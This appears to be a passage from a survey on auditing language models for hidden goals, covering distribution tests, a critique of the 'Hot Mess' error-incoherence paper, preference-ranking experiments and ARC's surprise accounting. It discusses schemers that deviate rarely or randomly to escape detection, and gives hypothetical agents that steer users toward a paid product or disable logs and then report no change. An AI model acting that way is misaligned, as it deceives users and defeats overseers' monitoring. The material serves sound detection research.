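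### Comparing whole distributions

If an auditor repeats a prompt over several weeks, the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical question: could two sets of answers have come from the same distribution? The recommended test uses a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

distance² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

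Two texts might count as similar, for instance, if they have the same characters in many of the same positions. To find out how large a distance chance would produce, the auditor shuffles all the answers, divides them into two new sets, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. The test requires only the answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, for auditors who have their own copy of the model the provider claims to be serving. They generate about 100 answers from the copy and rank the provider's answer among them by its probability under the copy. If the two models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to have any rank.

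An auditor could use the first test to check whether a paraphrase changes an assistant's behaviour at all, but the test is poorly suited to rare deviations. If a share q of the answers comes from a different distribution, the squared distance is proportional to q². The squared distance from a faultless assistant is therefore 10,000 times smaller for an assistant that deviates on 1% of runs than for one that deviates on every run.

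The test is also poor at detecting subtle changes that affect every answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on providers that secretly serve a compressed version of a model. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate of false alarms. Running the same model on different software could also produce a false result. The auditor will usually learn more by classifying each answer as a deviation or not and then comparing the rates.

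### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues asked what share of a model's errors is consistent. For each question they split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over all the questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error on every run of a question, and 1 if the average answer is right and all the error comes from scatter.

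They applied this to several kinds of task.

| Task | Target | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge), multiple choice | The correct option | 10 sets of worked examples before the question, with 3 runs of each |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 software repairs | Passing every automatic test | 30 runs |
| Model-Written Evals, on topics such as accepting shutdown | The answer labelled as aligned | 30 runs |
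| Toy optimizer | The lowest point of a mathematical bowl | 4,096 starting points |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question because the averages over all questions stabilized at about 30 samples. The estimates for individual questions may not have stabilized, since further runs can still produce rare answers.

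The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so a second comparison was made within each question, between runs with more reasoning than the median and runs with less. The longer runs were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions. Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

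The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than the smaller ones. On the hardest fifth of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, while Llama 3 showed no rise. Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to get lower coherence rankings from the second. The survey is evidence about how people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence", but provides little evidence about how AI systems fail.

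For the toy optimizer, Hägele and colleagues trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a simple program that moves downhill towards the lowest point of a stretched, four-dimensional bowl. They then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers read as a sign that models learn the right objective before they become reliable at pursuing it. But the models always chose the most likely token, so the variance comes from the different starting points rather than from random sampling, and a second run from the same point would end in the same place.

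Finally, to test whether averaging helps, they had o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities from E answers at a time. The variance fell as 1/E, as statistical theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. If an error consists of a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.009 and error-incoherence from 90% to 47%. Averaging works for answers, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a file.

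Hägele and colleagues concluded from these results that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal".

### From variance to "no goal"

A short calculation shows what is wrong with this step. Suppose an assistant takes one particular wrong action with probability q on every run, and the right action otherwise. Score the wrong action 1 and the right one 0. The average squared error is q, and the average score is also q, so

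bias² = q²

variance = q − q² = q(1 − q)

error-incoherence = q(1 − q)/q = 1 − q

An assistant that steers taxpayers towards the same product in 10% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%, even though all its errors are in the same direction. If it does so in 1% of runs, its error-incoherence is 99%. Hägele and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the result follows directly from their formula for SWE-bench.

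Errors without any direction barely score higher. The table compares two models on a four-option multiple-choice question, using the Brier score, one of the paper's squared-error measures. One model always makes the same error, and the other spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options.

| Share of runs with a wrong answer | Error-incoherence, always the same wrong option | Error-incoherence, spread over three options |
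|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 93% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.993% |

Error-incoherence thus mostly reflects how often a model errs on the questions it gets wrong at least once. It can identify a wrong goal that prevails on most runs of a question, but if a competing goal appears in only one run in a hundred, we should expect a score of 99%.

Even errors that the prompt fully determines can count as variance. The GPQA and MMLU experiments paired each question with ten different sets of worked examples, one set per prompt. If one set always triggered a certain wrong answer and the other nine never did, error-incoherence would again be 90%, even though an auditor who compared the sets could predict the error perfectly.

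The main results for multiple-choice questions use another version of the split, based on the logarithms of probabilities, and Graham and colleagues found that it exaggerates the problem. When each answer is a single letter, the average in this version lies almost entirely on the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias nearly vanishes and error-incoherence is close to 1, however rarely the model errs. With the paper's own code, a model that is right 8 times out of 9 scores 1.000, and one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scores 0.125. A model that divides its answers evenly between three options scores 0.940, so the usually correct model appears less coherent than one that guesses. (For the leading models, the main results rest on stated probabilities for each option instead of single letters. Hägele and colleagues report that both formats lead to the same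 qualitative picture.)

The method of combining questions can also, by itself, make the score rise with model size. For single-letter answers, the overall score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the question, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, a weak model might always give the same wrong answer to 50 questions and be right in 8 out of 10 runs on each of another 50. Over ten runs of each question, it gives 600 wrong answers, of which 100 differ from its usual answer, so it scores 17%. A stronger model that always solves the first 50 questions and gets each of the others right in 9 out of 10 runs departs from its usual answer 50 times, half as often as the weak model, but scores 100% because those are its only errors.

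Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the paper's data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Three of them measure only how much the answers vary, regardless of which answer is correct, for example how often two runs disagree. The fourth is how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On GPQA and on the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest. Larger models thus contradicted themselves less, even where error-incoherence went up.

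### The dispute over the paper

Many of these weaknesses came up in public soon after the paper appeared. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, RobertM first objects to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English it suggests confusion, but by the paper's definition a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, but RobertM sees no reason for that to reassure anyone about the model's goals.

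Hägele and colleagues conceded the point about the word. One of them wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that the text had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. They then revised the paper, which now uses "error-incoherence" throughout, and the accompanying blog post. In the original post, they had called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents. In the revised version, they call them "a piece of evidence" and add that the need for well-defined targets limits what they can measure about hidden objectives. They still predict in the paper's abstract that AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

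RobertM argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how the experiments are weighted, since the survey and the toy optimizer both suggested that larger models were less coherent. The re-measurement by Graham and colleagues leaves little support for the idea that larger language models become less consistent. The original team's weaker claim, that scale doesn't reliably lower the share of error due to variance, still holds, but it can be true even if models contradict themselves less and less as they grow.

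RobertM separately objects that the small models in the toy optimizer experiment were biased because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming for a different point. All the models learned from a program with the correct objective, so the experiment had no competing goal to detect. Hägele and colleagues themselves say that bias would probably come to dominate if the training objective were wrong.

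The finding that longer reasoning goes with more scatter has held up best, though its cause is uncertain. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available options than a short one. The extra scatter would then be a property of the questions rather than the models. Comparing runs on the same question can't rule this out, because the longer runs may be the ones that had room to reach an unusual answer. Whatever its cause, the correlation is real, and it is useful evidence that many errors on long tasks won't repeat from run to run.

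The measure also combines different kinds of failure on long tasks. Another critic distinguishes an agent that loses track of a safety instruction it read much earlier, one that never looks up a danger it could easily have discovered, and one that takes everything into account and still chooses the harmful action. The critic expects the first kind to explain most of the rise with task length. The critic didn't test this prediction, but a good test would be to rerun the failures with the instruction repeated just before the decision, and then with a tool for requesting more information. Failures that persist in both conditions would be the most likely to reflect the model's values.

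The exchange about schemers (systems that hide a goal of their own) matters most for goal attribution. RobertM complained that the paper rules them out by assumption. One of the researchers answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a schemer that acts against its users on most runs of a tested prompt. But a schemer that acts against them on 1% of runs has an error-incoherence of 99%, and one that behaves well throughout the test adds no errors, so it doesn't affect the score.

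A commenter who defended the paper argued that schemers should behave consistently, because an agent that can work out the best action for its goal has no need to choose at random. Random variation would then count against the hypothesis of a capable agent with the wrong goal. This argument has some merit, but another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is often random. In the inspection game, for example, an employee who shirks on a predictable schedule will be caught. A system trying to avoid detection has the same reason to vary its behaviour. Even the paper's defender described the results as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable systems will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

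The same researcher argued that high variance would still be good news, because any goal a model pursued without being trained to would at least vary across copies of the model and over time. Whether this is reassuring depends on whether an assistant that has deviated once keeps deviating for the rest of the task, which the experiments didn't measure.

### Direction and persistence

Repeated runs can answer both of the questions that error-incoherence leaves open. To measure direction, the auditor can take all pairs of wrong answers to the same question and calculate the share that match. This share is 100% for the model that always makes the same error and about 33% for the one that spreads its errors over three options, whatever their error rates. At an error rate of 10%, a thousand runs yield about 100 wrong answers, which is more than enough, while the 30 runs in the Hot Mess experiments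 would yield about three.

In open-ended tasks, errors that serve the same goal may look very different, so the auditor has to compare the outcomes they would promote. Ideally, the judge making this comparison doesn't know which goal is suspected.

Errors that agree with each other could still come from a systematic mistake, so the next step is to change what the errors would achieve. For example, an assistant's tax errors might all favour one product. If the prompt says that this product is no longer on sale, an assistant whose goal is to sell it no longer has a reason to misstate the tax, but one that misunderstands the tax rule will probably keep making the errors.

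To measure persistence, the auditor has to look at several actions within one transcript, the full record of a single run. Two agents might each deviate on 10% of their steps over 100 transcripts of ten steps. The first decides afresh at every step, so its roughly 100 deviations fall in about 65 transcripts. The second effectively decides once, at the start of each transcript, so it deviates at all ten steps in about 10 transcripts and never in the others. Each step has an error-incoherence of 90% for both agents, but a harmful plan that requires ten deviations in a row would succeed once in ten billion attempts with the first agent and once in ten with the second.

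The SWE-bench score doesn't distinguish such agents either, because it is the sum of errors calculated separately for each automatic test. A model that fails every test on 10% of its runs gets the same score as one that fails each test independently 10% of the time. In reply to RobertM's essay, the research team acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript occur together.

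An auditor can test whether one deviation leads to more by branching the transcript. The auditor first generates 100 continuations from just after the first deviation, then replaces that deviation with a good action, leaves everything before it unchanged, and generates 100 more. If later deviations are frequent in both sets, something earlier in the transcript, such as a misread instruction, is probably responsible. If they are frequent only in the first set, the deviation itself leads to more.

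Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so an agent that keeps deviating may only be imitating its earlier actions. The content of the later deviations helps show whether it is. An agent that repeats one careless command ten times may be copying itself. Imitation is much less likely to explain an agent that disables a log, then alters a permission, and then reports that nothing has changed, because these actions have little in common except what they would achieve together.

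## Choice experiments: whether inconsistent preferences are noise

Researchers also look for a model's goals by making it choose between pairs of options. If the model has a settled goal, its choices should follow a ranking of the options from best to worst. Researchers treat this ranking as the attributed goal and each choice that goes against it as a deviation.

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak, the kayak over a parrot, and the parrot over the horse. No single ranking fits all three choices, which together form a *preference cycle*. The model may follow one ranking unreliably, switch between several rankings, or have no ranking.

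### One ranking with noise

A *random utility model* treats each option's value as fluctuating by chance, and assumes that the agent chooses whichever option has the highest value at that moment. In the version that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the values follow bell curves. Option x has an average value μx and a spread σx, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its average. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a score θ and uses a slightly different curve:

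P(x over y) = e^(θx) / (e^(θx) + e^(θy))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options.

Suppose the model chooses the horse over the kayak in 70% of runs, and the kayak over the parrot in 70%, so the odds are 7 to 3 each time. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so the model should choose the horse over the parrot with odds of 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. If a researcher asks each of the three questions only once, the answers will form a cycle 15% of the time, even though the ranking never changes. One cycle is therefore weak evidence against a ranking, so researchers look at the percentages instead.

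*Weak stochastic transitivity* means that if the model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it also chooses x over z at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* means that, in the same case, the model chooses x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of the other two choices. Any model that adds independent noise from the same distribution to every option's score satisfies the strong condition.

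A model that switches between rankings can violate both. Suppose it ranks horse > kayak > parrot in 40% of runs, parrot > horse > kayak in 30%, and kayak > parrot > horse in 30%. It then chooses the horse over the kayak 70% of the time and the kayak over the parrot 70% of the time, but the parrot over the horse 60% of the time. Every run follows a ranking, yet the majority choices form a cycle. Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785. A mixture of rankings still limits the choice rates. Given the two 70% rates, at least 40% of runs must rank the horse above the kayak and the kayak above the parrot, so the model must choose the horse over the parrot at least 40% of the time.

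| Hypothesis | How often the model must choose the horse over the parrot |
|---|---|
| Thurstone, equal spreads | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry | 84% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Some mixture of rankings | At least 40% |

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that randomly sampling a token is a random utility model. Sampling is equivalent to adding noise, scaled by the temperature, to the model's score for each token and then picking the token with the highest total. When a model answers with one letter, its answers to a single prompt therefore fit the Bradley–Terry formula automatically. But the model computes new scores for every prompt, so the value it assigns to a kayak may change when the alternative is a parrot. If the exact probabilities for three questions are inconsistent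 with one another, the cause must be a change in the scores between prompts, not sampling randomness.

In one set of tests, twelve models chose between investment portfolios, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. The strength of their preferences was less stable and could change when an option moved to a different position or when the menu included a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two.

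### Five hundred events and few cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They asked 23 models, 18 of them with open weights, which of two events they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times with the events in each order, at temperature 1. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select pairs that seemed close in value or involved events with few comparisons so far.

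They then fitted Thurstone's model, giving each event its own average value and spread. The fitted values predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles. The largest had cycles in less than 1% of triples, whereas coin tosses would produce them in a quarter. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of these values are troubling. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

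A low cycle rate shows that one ranking describes most choices, but it reveals little about a small group of exceptions. Suppose a model follows one ranking of the 500 events but reverses 100 of the comparisons. Each reversed comparison belongs to 498 triples, so at most 49,800 of the 20.7 million triples, or 0.24%, can contain a cycle. That limit holds even if all 100 reversals favour the same company.

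### When "always A" counts as indifference

Models sometimes pick the option labelled "A" whichever event it describes. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" gets a preference of 50%, the same as a model that answers at random.

They defend averaging over the two orders by arguing that models have learned to pick the same letter in both orders when they are indifferent. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when asked to choose between a car and $3,000, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Across many models, Thurstone's model also predicted choices much better after averaging.

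The car example is persuasive, because position decided the answer only when the options were close in value. The better fit is weaker evidence, because a ranking of events can't represent an effect of position, so removing the effect would improve the fit whatever its cause. Averaging over the two orders can also understate a real preference. Suppose a model scores the horse 1 point higher than the kayak, and being listed first adds 3 points to either option. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model chooses the horse 98% of the time when the horse comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, although the difference in value alone would give 73%. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by estimating the effect of position as a separate term.

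Averaging discards the information that an auditor of residuals needs. If a model always picks the first option, someone who knows this needs almost no bits to describe 20 answers to the same question, while someone who believes the model is indifferent needs 20, one for each answer. The residual is perfectly predictable, but it looks like pure noise in the averaged data.

### A test of a single noisy ranking

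Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus noise can explain inconsistent choices. Seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine dilemmas), which American city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four different prompts. The test had four steps:

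1. For each item, calculate the average share of comparisons that it wins.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the result of each comparison from the difference between the two items' averages. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls when the difference grows.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of choices from this curve, and measure how far each set violates strong transitivity.
4. Compare these violations with those in the real choices.

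The real violations were significantly larger than the simulated ones in all 27 combinations of model and task with detailed results, even when the researchers analysed each prompt and presentation order separately. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter.

Chawla and colleagues write that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the results, and the models they reject include Thurstone's model as Mazeika's team used it. Their test doesn't rule out that model, because it assumes that every option has the same kind of noise, whereas Mazeika's version gives each option its own spread. Suppose three options have averages of 1, 0 and −0.1, with spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The first beats the second almost every time, but beats the third only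 54% of the time. This violates strong transitivity by 46 percentage points, although there is only one ranking and the noise is independent.

A weaker condition would cover this case. When the noise is independent and follows bell curves, whatever their spreads, the model must choose x over z at least as often as the *smaller* of the other two percentages. Weak transitivity must also hold, because each majority choice goes to the option with the higher average. One of the published examples violates both conditions, so unequal spreads can't explain it. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. However, the researchers picked this example out of 19,600 possible triples, so it doesn't show how much of the total violation would remain under a test that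 allowed for unequal spreads.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent rankings because it learned from many authors and raters with different values. In their mixture model, each answer either comes from one of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores, selected at random with fixed probabilities, or is chosen at random with equal probability for each option. To test whether the extra flexibility helped, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in those pairs from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine dilemmas.

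The method gives a plausible picture of human moral choices. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors protecting doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The method found only one component in Gemma 4 31B's choices, and it resembled the largest human component.

But several rankings can't be the whole explanation. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking with uniform noise in all eight. Three of these involved Gemma 4 31B. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest violations of all, but its mixture had only one ranking. Predicting better than the Bradley–Terry model shows only that the choices contain structure that model misses. The comparison did not include a model with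 one ranking and unequal spreads.

Multiple components need not come from multiple values either. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, Denver, the 19th largest American city, ranked 3rd in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the dominant one. Population is a factual question, so the difference between these rankings is not evidence of competing values. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". When the question is about values, a systematic mistake of this kind can look like a second goal.

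### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied a stricter test. They asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, such as someone throwing rocks at cows or a former general publicly refusing to buy American products. Each act violated one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairs of principles, and there were 60 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels, two presentation orders and five models.

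The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly, so the results contain no sampling error. For each set of seven options, they tested whether a single ranking matched the model's choice in every pair at least 50% of the time, whether one did so at least 90% of the time (a decisive ranking), and whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce the probabilities for all 21 pairs.

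| Model | One ranking (of 12 sets) | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings | After averaging all 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | One ranking and mixture both fit |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Both fit |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Both fit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Both fit |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | Neither fits |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | |

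Thirty-six of the 60 sets fitted a ranking, whereas only about one in 400 would have done so if the models had favoured one side of each pair at random. However, the rankings were fragile. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two acts in every question changed the ranking or changed which triples violated transitivity. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least bad in the reversed order.

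A position effect can even create a ranking where there is none. Suppose a researcher lists the seven principles and, in every pair, puts the act that violates the earlier principle on the list first. A model that always answers "1" will appear to rank the principles decisively, in exactly the order of the list. If the researcher swaps the acts, its apparent ranking will reverse. Grok's near-reversals look like this, so a decisive ranking is weak evidence of a real one unless it stays the same when the acts are swapped. GPT-5.2 gave the same decisive ranking in both orders at one severity level.

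Averaging the 12 sets for each model concealed nearly all of this. Four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, always with physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its separate sets did. In Wasson and colleagues' table, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the decisive one that survived the change of order, although they state that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. The agreement on physical harm and disloyalty may also come from the examples, since people had rated the physical harm as more serious than the disloyalty at every severity level.

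### Reconciling the two studies

These results conflict with the idea that a mixture of rankings explains inconsistent choices. The mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted are a special case of the ones Wasson and colleagues tested, because a noisy ranking is a mixture of rankings and a coin toss is an even mixture of a ranking and its reverse. Even the most flexible mixture failed for 47 of the 60 sets.

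Part of the answer may be that one study compared how well models predict, while the other tested whether a mixture fits exactly. When an AI system is confident, an exact test can fail over small deviations. If the system chooses x over y and y over z with near certainty, but x over z only 95% of the time, no mixture of rankings can reproduce the three numbers, even though they are only 5 points from a perfect ranking. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the mixture test, and in a decisive set no triple of options can miss the mixture condition by more than 10 points. Some of the other failures may also be small, but the paper doesn't report their sizes and leaves the numerical tolerance blank.

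Pooling is another likely cause. Suppose a model always prefers horse to kayak, kayak to parrot, and parrot to horse in one presentation order, and always has the opposite preferences in the other. No mixture of rankings can produce either cycle. But the average of the two is 50% for every pair, which an even mixture of any ranking and its reverse reproduces. Averaging can therefore create a fit to a mixture where there was none, and Wasson and colleagues note that averaging choices that already fit a mixture always gives choices that fit one too. Chawla and colleagues repeated their transitivity test within each prompt and order, but fitted the mixture to choices pooled over all eight conditions. A model whose ranking depends on the wording would therefore seem to have several rankings, even though the prompt determines which one it follows.

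The two studies also obtained answers differently. Several models in the mixture study reasoned before answering, and a model may settle on one way of looking at the problem each time it reasons, which resembles drawing a ranking at random. The moral study used the probabilities of the first token, so its models could not reason before answering.

Researchers could resolve much of the conflict by fitting the mixture separately for each prompt and order, and by reporting how far each set of choices is from the nearest mixture. They could also ask a reasoning model to make several comparisons in one run. If the model has drawn a ranking for that run, its answer to one comparison should help predict the others. Researchers would need to control for question order, because a model may adjust its later answers to agree with its earlier ones.

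### Inconsistent prices

Numerical answers allow a more demanding test than choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers. If the person would pay $500 for one room and $400 for another, and both rooms have the same price, the change should be $100.

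The researchers asked each question 15 times and found the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers. They did this for nine groups of questions per model, three each about flights, apartments and hotels. For five models, no set of values fitted any of the nine groups within sampling error. The same was true of four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45% for hotels.

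The answers differed most clearly between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, they differed significantly in 42 to 88% of comparisons and favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13%. The form of the question predicts the answer, so the inconsistencies are structured. But the models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistencies are evidence about how the models make estimates and only weak evidence about their own preferences.

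### Ladders of better and better outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 events from Mazeika's study and wrote seven versions of each, making one desirable or undesirable feature progressively stronger or weaker. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements, ten times in each order, at temperature 0. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The researchers counted the events for which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

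On average, only 59.5% of curves passed across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% for a base model, not yet trained to be an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could still distinguish better steps on the ladders from worse ones, choosing the better step in 97.3% of direct comparisons. When the steps were compared with other statements, the models' choices also generally moved in the right direction, with a statistically significant trend in 77.2% of cases.

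Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 (from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest) but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5. Larger models did not reliably do better, which is evidence against the claim that consistency grows with scale.

The pass rate is hard to interpret, though, because a curve that stays at 100% on every step also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of curves with a significant trend (58.0%). Its curves were nearly flat, so its pass rate may be high partly because its choices barely responded to the changes.

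Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures can't be simple noise, because noise would affect all subjects equally. Without reasoning, an average of 38% of the curves for personal freedom passed, compared with 68% of those for human and animal lives. The subject helps predict the failures, so by definition they are structured. But uniform noise would also cause more failures where the options are closer in value, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the models hold conflicting values about personal freedom.

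The temperature setting is better evidence against chance, because at temperature 0 most of the dips would recur if the researchers repeated the experiment. The dips may still be quirks of particular sentences. An auditor could test this by writing ten wordings of each step and checking whether the dips stay in the same place on the ladder.

### A second goal as a second ranking

Suppose an assistant recommends tax software. Alpha and Beta are free, while Gold and Silver are paid products from the same company. In 90% of runs, the assistant ranks them by how much they would help the user: Alpha, Beta, Gold, Silver. In the other 10%, a competing goal determines the ranking, which is Gold, Silver, Alpha, Beta.

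The assistant then always chooses Alpha over Beta, and chooses either of them over Gold 90% of the time. Its majority choices contain no cycle, and the helpful ranking passes even the decisive test. Strong transitivity fails because the assistant chooses Alpha over Gold less often than it chooses Alpha over Beta. But a single ranking would predict almost exactly the same percentages for these three products if Gold's value fluctuated much more than the others', so the failure doesn't reveal the competing goal.

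The choice between Gold and Silver is more informative. The competing goal raises the value of both products together, so the assistant still chooses Gold over Silver every time. If their values varied independently along bell curves, the assistant could choose Gold at most 90% of the time, and only 50% if both had the same spread. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from one ranking whose noise affects several items at once. For an auditor, it matters more which options rise and fall together and whether they share a beneficiary, though even a shared beneficiary could result from a systematic mistake.

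If the competing goal determined the ranking in every run, the assistant would always rank Gold and Silver first and would pass every test in this section. Consistency tests can reveal a conflict between goals, but they can't detect a goal that always determines the ranking. To detect that, someone has to compare the ranking with the one the developer intended, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the value of human lives.

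Rankings from forced choices also only partly predict freer behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire. Even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value only a little more than 60% of the time.

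## Evidence from inside the model: surprise accounting

If an assistant would deviate only on requests that nobody has sent yet, no test of its record can detect this. But its developer also has the model's weights, the numbers the network uses to turn a prompt into probabilities. In principle, the weights determine what the assistant would do on every possible request.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain a neural network's behaviour mathematically from its weights. Most researchers who study the internals of networks look for explanations that people can at least partly understand. ARC argues in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that a full explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, so people would need an algorithm to use it for them.

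### Proofs and heuristic explanations

A proof that a network never misbehaves would be the best possible evidence. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC explains why it doesn't expect to get one. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list, and then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound. Shorter proofs relied on an understanding of how the network worked, but their bounds were looser. A proof has to allow for the worst way the parts of a network could interact, even when those interactions have little to do with the behaviour being studied, and these allowances add up.

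A *heuristic explanation* instead assumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, and no one has found a reason to change it. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be revised. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the same small transformer, whose estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. The drawback, as when looking for structure in a residual, is that the estimate is only as good as the search for connections.

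An example from ARC shows what an explanation should include and what it should leave to chance. A circuit has 100 binary inputs and outputs 1 for 49% of all input combinations, but we would expect 50% if we assumed independence. With 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, such a gap can't be an accident. Perhaps several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, which makes them correlated. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The share of heads in 1,024 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the 1-point gap needs no further explanation. In that case, the explanation should include the fact that only ten inputs matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases one by one.

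### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

*Surprise accounting* measures how good an explanation is:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + bits of surprise left given the explanation

The sum resembles a two-part code. ARC illustrates it with a circuit that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the results. Some connections contain a NOT, which reverses the signal. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

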